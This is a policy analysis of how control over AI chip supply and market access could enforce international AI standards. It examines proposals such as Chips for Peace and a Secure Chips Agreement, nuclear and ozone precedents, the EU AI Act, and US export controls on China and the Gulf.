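Designers and foundries can cut off only future supply, so a violator keeps the chips it has. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that this is less of a problem than it seems, because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile is soon outdated. If a country with 5% of the world's compute could get no more chips while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to 2% after one year and 0.8% after two.

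However, the country's existing machines would keep working. It would still have a million H100e out of a world stock of 20 million, enough for many training runs above the EU threshold. Losing new chips would therefore do little to deter a country that wants to train one dangerous model, though it would be a heavy penalty for one that wants to compete with the leading developers.

Belfield also discusses chip designs that would extend the threat to machines already sold. A chip could require a regularly renewed certificate and slow down or stop without it. It could also block a large training run until several parties had approved it cryptographically. A simpler design would limit the speed of connections between exported chips, so that buyers could not join them into a large cluster. Ansari considers these controls among the least mature mechanisms. Buyers may also refuse to depend on chips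 that a foreign government can switch off.

A violator can replace lost supply sooner the more warning it has had. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Farrell and Newman note that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication. A country that fears a chip embargo can likewise build up its own chip industry, rent chips abroad or build ties with smugglers before anyone accuses it of a violation.

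An embargo also costs the supplier money. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warns that overly strict controls would cut American technology companies off from major foreign markets and probably slow AI development. It recommends using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". Such deals would make chips less useful for enforcing an AI standard, because if the US government had promised a country chips in return for keeping its distance from China, it would hesitate to stop deliveries over a missing safety report.

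### Three proposals that tie supply to standards

Several proposals would make access to chips or markets depend on compliance with an international standard. The most detailed are *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who withholds what |
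|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new International AI Organization, together with national regulators and companies | The organisation certifies countries; national regulators check companies | Members refuse AI products from uncertified countries, and can refuse to sell them chips |
| O'Keefe | Member states, by negotiation | Experts from a central organisation, other members, and influential states' intelligence services | Members cut expelled states off from chips and leading models |
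| Belfield | A new International AI Agency | The agency, alongside national regulators | Members refuse large quantities of leading chips to countries the agency has not found compliant |

Trager and colleagues base their proposed organisation on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and measures against money laundering. It would examine whether a country had adopted the required laws and could enforce them. For example, a country might have to license models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and data centers with more than 1,000 chips.

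To keep its own certificate, a country might also have to restrict trade with uncertified countries. International agreements are often weak because each member would rather leave it to the others to punish a violator. Under this rule, though, a member that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own access to the market. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could collapse if a key state left, because the remaining members would then have less reason to stay.

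The main objection to this plan is that rivals could use the organisation to learn the secrets of leading developers. Trager and colleagues reply that each country would inspect its own companies, and the organisation would judge only the country's laws and regulators. This protects secrets but weakens verification, because national inspectors can catch a company that deceives its government but are no help if the government itself is cheating. Trager and colleagues themselves cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who remarked that a sign saying a building's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible than one from an inspection company.

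O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, adds a commitment to share the benefits of AI. Countries that gain most from it would offer other members subsidised access to leading models, computing capacity or cash. Members would also regulate their own developers and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members. The most serious objection is that China is building its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, exclusion will put much less pressure on it. O'Keefe replies that China might have to be admitted. That is sensible, but a member that made its own chips would have little to fear from expulsion.

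O'Keefe also acknowledges that the plan suits private AI development best. A government may be stricter with a company than with a project of its own that it considers vital to national security.

Belfield's plan would begin with a chip registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could be enough to build it. Later, auditors would hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip, and manufacturers would add security features. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the final phase. The early phases would be useful even if governments never agreed on the final one.

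Critics could object that withholding chips encourages smuggling and the growth of rival suppliers. Belfield replied in September 2024 that American export controls already created these incentives, and that most assessments had found little smuggling. Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled, which makes his claim about smuggling hard to maintain.

### Lessons from nuclear exports

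Belfield's model is Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA inspections and accounting checks, known as safeguards. Exporters found that such conditions work poorly unless every exporter insists on the same ones. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions.

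Nuclear suppliers still set different conditions for years. In 1979, Argentina chose a West German reactor over a cheaper Canadian one, partly because Canada demanded safeguards on all of Argentina's nuclear activities and West Germany did not. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made the stricter condition its general rule in 1992. Such export control groups also have a "no undercut" policy, which Trager and colleagues describe as a way to stop buyers from shopping around for a willing seller.

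The nuclear rules worked as well as they did because there were few suppliers, customers needed fuel and parts for decades, and the major powers all wanted to prevent new countries from getting nuclear weapons. AI chips have even fewer suppliers. According to Belfield, each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chip customers also need regular new supplies.

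Trager and colleagues point out that the major powers agree far less about AI than about the spread of nuclear weapons. Chips also have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe notes, so an embargo would hurt more innocent users and cost the supplier more sales. Even nuclear exporters sometimes put other interests first. In 2008, they exempted India from their general export rule at America's request, although India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

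The treaty's inspections also mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building any. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to prove that they are disarming. In AI, the compliance of the most advanced countries matters most. The nuclear precedent is therefore evidence that suppliers can pressure their customers, but not that anyone can pressure the suppliers.

### Lessons from the Montreal Protocol

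The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped exporting to them. Non-members that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt. The rest lost suppliers and customers every time another country joined. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

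There were other reasons besides the trade limits. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund. China and India joined only after members had agreed on the fund, so it is hard to tell how much the trade limits achieved by themselves.

A chip agreement could grow in the same way if the main suppliers joined at the start. Whether countries could comply without giving up much would depend on the standard. Reporting a training run takes little effort, but a country that accepted a cap on compute would give up something that has no substitute.

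Trade limits on AI products would be harder to apply than limits on CFCs. A customs officer can test whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. In 1993, however, the protocol's members concluded that they could not feasibly ban goods made with CFCs that no longer contained them. Trager and colleagues' import rule would face the same problem, because a machine part that AI helped to design looks like any other. The rule would be more practical for services that give customers direct access to a model.

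Atmospheric measurements also help to verify compliance with the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and other researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. A secret AI training run leaves no similar evidence in the air for neighbouring countries to measure.

### Who can put pressure on the suppliers

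Other countries cannot cut the United States off from American chips. If the United States broke a standard, the other members of a chip agreement could expel it, but they would be expelling their main supplier. China buys many foreign chips, but its own production already gives it considerable protection against a cutoff. Withholding chips would limit how many sites like Huawei's at Horinger it could build, but would not stop it from using the sites it already has.

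American chip designers depend on a few foreign suppliers. Taiwan could stop making and packaging their chips, and South Korea could withhold much of the memory that goes into them. Either step would reduce new supply within months. The Netherlands could refuse to sell or maintain ASML's lithography machines, but factories would keep using their existing machines until they needed parts. Japan supplies materials that chip factories use continuously, so an embargo would take effect as the factories' stocks ran down.

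It is much less likely that any of them would use this power to enforce an AI standard against the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. An embargo would also devastate their companies, which sell most of these products to American customers or to factories that supply those customers. Belfield attributes these countries' support for American chip controls to shared concern about China and to their alliances with Washington, neither of which would be a reason to act against the United States.

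A dispute between Japan and South Korea shows the limits of even a strong position in the supply chain. In 2019, Japan tightened export licences for three chipmaking materials that South Korean factories needed. The factories kept running, and South Korean companies found other suppliers and increased production at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after relations improved.

The smaller suppliers have more influence when the United States needs their help. It can stop sales of Nvidia chips to a third country by itself, but it needs the Netherlands and Japan to keep that country from equipping its own chip factories. In return, the Dutch and Japanese governments could ask for concessions such as a say in the standard or inspections of American data centers. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members of a chip alliance from acting alone. The smaller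 suppliers are in the best position to demand these procedures before they join.

### The European Union's market

The EU has leverage over AI developers even though it hosts little of the world's compute. This market power comes from having many customers, and Farrell and Newman distinguish it from control of a hub. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and restrict its sale, so control over market access helps with both verification and enforcement.

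The Commission can fine a provider of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. With a 90% chance of detection, that fine would deter violations worth up to $1.35 billion to the company, but with a 30% chance, it would deter only those worth up to $450 million. Exclusion from the EU market could cost the company more. If it earned a fifth of its revenue there, $10 billion of annual sales would be at risk.

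Loss of access to its market is roughly the most the EU can threaten. A company that expected to lose more by complying could leave the European market or delay its products there. Market access gives the EU no leverage over a government project that sells nothing, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Researchers disagree about whether the Act changes what companies do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules will spread less easily than the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that handle personal data and had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra risk assessments and disclosures only for Europe.

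The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Each side is probably right about different duties, since a company can write a report just for EU regulators but can't limit its protection of a model's weights to Europe. The EU is therefore likely to have more influence abroad over security and training methods than over paperwork.

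The Commission must also be willing to use its powers. Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers enforcement against leading developers politically fragile and points to repeated delays in carrying out the Act. The Commission might hold back because a large fine on an American company could lead to American tariffs, for example, and each such reason lowers the expected penalty.

### The objection that leaders would stay ahead

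Countries without much compute have good reason to suspect that a chip agreement would keep them behind. The agreement's members would decide who could buy chips, and the countries that already had the most compute would have the greatest influence. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this an unfair division between countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not, as they do the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He expects that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access.

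Some policy advice confirms the suspicion that safeguards on compute are partly meant to limit competition. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the United States help build secure data centers in the Gulf, with safeguards to ensure that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not overtake it in AI compute. A Gulf government facing such conditions could not easily tell whether a safeguard was meant to prevent theft or competition.

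The countries concerned have also had little part in writing the rules. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024. Five were Latin American, the rest were wealthy, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

Trager and colleagues would reserve seats on their proposed organisation's board for countries with and without leading AI industries. They mention the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, as a model for sharing power. Its environmental, social and economic members form three chambers with equal voting power. Board seats would give poorer countries a say in the standard, but exporting governments would still decide whether to ship chips.

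O'Keefe's benefit-sharing would give recipient countries something more tangible, but he warns that a country could take chips and model weights from the programme and then leave. Members could prevent this by keeping the models in foreign data centres and offering access that they could withdraw at any time. Members would have this leverage only while the recipients remained dependent, which is part of what the recipients object to, and giving them more independence would weaken it.

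The objection would be weaker if the rules also applied to the leading countries. An exporter that demanded inspections of data centers in Abu Dhabi could open its own in Virginia to the same inspectors. It would have to do so voluntarily, since the importing countries have no chips to withhold from it.

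## What the US chip export controls have shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the main real-world test of whether a government can use a concentrated supply of computing power against a rival, in this case by denying it chips. They are much weaker evidence about whether offering chips can persuade a country to meet an AI standard, because the United States has never made China such an offer. American agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are a closer test, because they made supply conditional on security and reporting.

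### From the first controls to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Restricting the equipment made it harder for China to replace the chips it could no longer buy.

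BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. According to Mondaq, BIS added 13 organisations involved in AI development to the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist, and restricted foundries anywhere in the world from sending chips to listed companies. From November 2023, suppliers also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country.

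The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, extending licence requirements to the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies that would have been largely exempt. Dozens of countries in a middle tier, including the UAE and India, would have had national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that companies in these countries could apply for certification, which would give each one access to more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its entire country. In return, a company would have had to improve its compliance programme and reassess its business with arms-embargoed countries.

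That was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide system that offered chips in exchange for compliance with a standard, although the standard covered chip security rather than AI safety. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether it would work.

The announcement also left it unclear whether suppliers still needed licences to ship chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that they did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips these subsidiaries had received in the intervening year. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using those chips.

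Meanwhile, the United States had reopened part of the Chinese market. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. An exporter must meet several conditions:

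- Its shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
- American customers may not have to wait longer for their orders.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips.
- The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

The conditions the United States attaches to supplying China with chips protect American customers and aim to keep the chips from military users. None of them requires a Chinese developer to test its models or report its training runs. The offer to supply chips on these terms seems to have had little commercial effect. In November 2026, Business Standard still described Nvidia as having lost access to China's domestic chip market.

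### The rule on remote access

BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips abroad. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Law firms' summaries agree on its main terms.

The rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country:

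12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounded figure of 750. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence.

At 50% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To pass it sooner at one foreign data center, a Chinese developer would therefore need a supplier or operator with a licence. The limit covers linked data centers that operate as a single pool, but a developer could still rent from several separate ones.

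Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month.

Suppliers must also find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the limit can apply to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. Suppliers must warn buyers about the limit when they deliver chips without a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access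 To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

A verifier could use these records, since they would connect chips to the customers who rent them. But the records would belong to companies and an American agency, and the companies would collect them to find Chinese customers. This rule would give a data center with no Chinese customers no reason to record what its chips were doing.

One exemption depends on what the chips are used for. Data centers may exceed the limit if they provide the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, and the supplier reports this to BIS. But the same chips could train a language model at other times, and without monitoring methods that researchers are still developing, BIS would mostly have to rely on the supplier's report.

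Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to those that have applied but are still waiting for an answer. The rule is only weeks old and existing customers are still in this transition period, so it is too early to judge its effect.

### Where China gets its compute

China has four main ways to obtain computing power despite the controls. The estimates come from different organisations and cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

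| Source of compute | Estimated size | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker chips designed for China | About 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100e (ChinaTalk) | Case-by-case licences, now also for the H200 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100e through 2025 (Epoch AI) | Prosecutions; proposed location checks |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million H100e in 2026 (Institute for Progress) | Licences above 12 million TPP since November 2026 |
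| Chinese chips | Huawei's output less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Restrictions on chipmaking equipment |

Renting was common long before the United States acted against it. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

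The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. The 2026 figure is close to the institute's estimate of about 1 million H100e out of 4.6 million, or 22%. The 2027 figure now depends on how many licences BIS grants and whether it can find data centers that don't apply for one.

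Some of the best Chinese models may have used chips that the United States does not allow China to import. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a social media post in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even if this is true, the companies could have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

Huawei's low output suggests that the restrictions on equipment have slowed China's efforts to replace Nvidia. After four years, China still depends on foreign chips, despite its size and its strong reason to make its own. But Nvidia supplies the whole world, so even a small fraction of its output could add substantially to China's compute. If Nvidia produced 20 million H100e in a year, for example, 4% would be 800,000, or about a sixth of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's compute.

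Software also slows the move away from Nvidia's chips, because most large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to train their models. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If that model is competitive, Huawei's chips will look like a practical substitute even for demanding training runs.

### Whether the controls worked

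Supporters of the controls can point out that China hosts about 10% of the world's AI compute and its companies own just over 5%, although it has some of the world's largest technology companies. Chinese developers have also been willing to rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, which is further evidence that they could not get enough at home.

Critics can point out that the best openly published models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. On this view, the controls cost American companies sales and gave Huawei a protected market, but did little to hold back Chinese AI.

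Both sides could be right, because they are measuring different things. A country can train a few excellent models with a small share of the world's compute, especially if its developers learn from foreign models and published research. But it will have more trouble running many experiments at once or serving hundreds of millions of users. The controls seem to have limited China's total compute more than the quality of its best models.

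Nobody knows how much compute China would have had without the controls. The controls also had large gaps for most of the period. If the Institute for Progress's total of 4.6 million H100 equivalents includes the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate, rented and smuggled chips together make up more than a third of China's compute. Stricter enforcement might have had a much larger effect, or it might have led China to develop its own chips sooner.

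The result is discouraging for a body that wants to stop a particular training run. After four years of restrictions by the world's most important chip supplier, China has far more compute than it would need to break a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, 4.6 million H100e could in principle perform that much computation in a little over an hour. The controls are more relevant to a standard that tries to slow a race between the largest developers, because total compute matters more in a race.

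### Conditional supply in the Gulf

The United States agreed in May 2025 to allow large exports of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to Mondaq (2026), the agreements include strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, allowing each to receive chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If a GB300 has about as much computing power as the earlier GB200, each company could receive the equivalent of roughly 90,000 H100s.

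According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, the US Commerce Department required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not disclose what these were. People familiar with the wider agreements said the deals included terms against diverting technology to American adversaries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions" to export to the UAE.

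The clearest known concession came before these approvals, when G42 promised to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft in 2024. Humain has also publicly vowed not to buy Huawei's equipment. These promises are good evidence that access to American technology can influence a company's choice of partners. They are weaker evidence that it could make a company accept an AI standard. Giving up Huawei is easier for a company that gets better chips in return, while a limit on training compute would reduce what the company could do with those chips.

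There is little public evidence of whether the companies have kept to the conditions. The United States has since made access easier for G42, possibly because it was satisfied with the company's conduct. But the rule that did so, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also cites the UAE's military cooperation against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Washington might have relaxed the controls for these reasons even if the UAE's record on chip security had been mediocre.

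Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies have been able to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. For G42 and Core42, this permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them separately. If they became American, the United States would have authority over the operator in addition to its conditions on the chips, which would give it a much stronger basis for demanding records. The July rule offered Humain nothing comparable.

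Other Emirati companies can ask BIS to add them to the approved list. BIS considers their ability to comply and their track record, and the government has 30 days to decide. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this process "undefined". A company that doesn't know which measures would earn approval has less reason to invest in them. An AI standard with published requirements would avoid this problem if the supplier's government followed it when deciding who gets chips.

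Approved companies are still subject to the limit on remote access. G42 can import chips without a licence, but it would need one to give a Chinese customer remote access to more than 12 million TPP.

Malaysia is a less formal example of conditional supply. American pressure most likely led it to require export permits and to plan a record of processor imports, but it is still one of the five countries that need licences. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are when it reviews licence applications. Further improvements to Malaysia's controls could therefore still bring it more chips.

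### Why the threat is hard to believe

American policy has changed too often for other countries to assume that the United States would carry out a threat to withhold chips. The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months. Middle-tier companies that spent those months preparing for certification gained little over those that waited, so many customers may decide to wait the next time a supplier demands compliance with a standard.

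China has also negotiated the suspension of a restriction. In 2025, BIS extended some of its controls to unlisted affiliates of blacklisted companies. Less than two months later, it suspended this Affiliates Rule in response to trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS has extended it to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Inmate Loses Export Privileges From Prison Cell*. A government could likewise trade away penalties for breaking an AI standard in return for commercial concessions.

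Commercial interests push in the same direction. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. The Trump administration also wants American technology to dominate the world market and has set up a programme to promote technology exports.

The government seems to have been divided over the November rule. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

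BIS has few enforcement officers abroad and relies heavily on companies to check each other. This is cheaper than sending inspectors, but a supplier that asks too many questions may lose the customer. Even a high-profile case may not lead to action. Business Standard reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has drawn criticism because his department has not put the cloud company Megaspeed on the Entity List over the smuggling allegations, which the company denies.

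The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. For a smuggler whose profit is half the value of the chips, a fine of twice their value would be a deterrent only if the chance of paying it were above 25%. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators have found 25% of diverted chips, and not every discovery leads to a fine. The most serious cases can also bring up to 20 years in prison, which may deter individuals more than any fine.

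Congress could make the controls harder for a president to reverse or trade away by writing them into law. On 12 November, three Republican committee chairmen asked for four bills to be included in the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. The AI Overwatch Act would codify controls on advanced chips, and the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over cloud services. The other two are the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with allies' exports of chipmaking equipment. Writing the controls into law would also leave less room to reward a country that had begun to comply.

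### The Pax Silica declaration

The United States can't maintain these controls alone. In December 2025, it launched Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel to strengthen technology supply chains. In November 2026, those six countries, the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the UAE signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains.

According to VOA (2026), the declaration's signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry relies on. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion. If they followed through, their customs services could share information about suspicious shipments, which would help keep a chip registry accurate. As reported, the declaration contains no standard for AI developers, no inspections and no penalties for members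 that fail to act.

The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers, did not sign the declaration, though both have cooperated with American controls in other ways. The MATCH Act would rely less on voluntary cooperation. If allies did not match American controls on chipmaking equipment, the United States would apply its own controls to their exports.

Signing did not bring favourable treatment either. At about the same time, BIS added Singapore to the list of countries to which exports need a licence. Under the same rule, Israeli chip designers cannot become "authorized" designers, so unless BIS has approved a designer individually, foundries need a licence to ship that designer's advanced chips.

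China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that it opposed closed, exclusive groups. China might see any later AI standard from the same countries as another attempt to contain it, even if the standard dealt only with safety.
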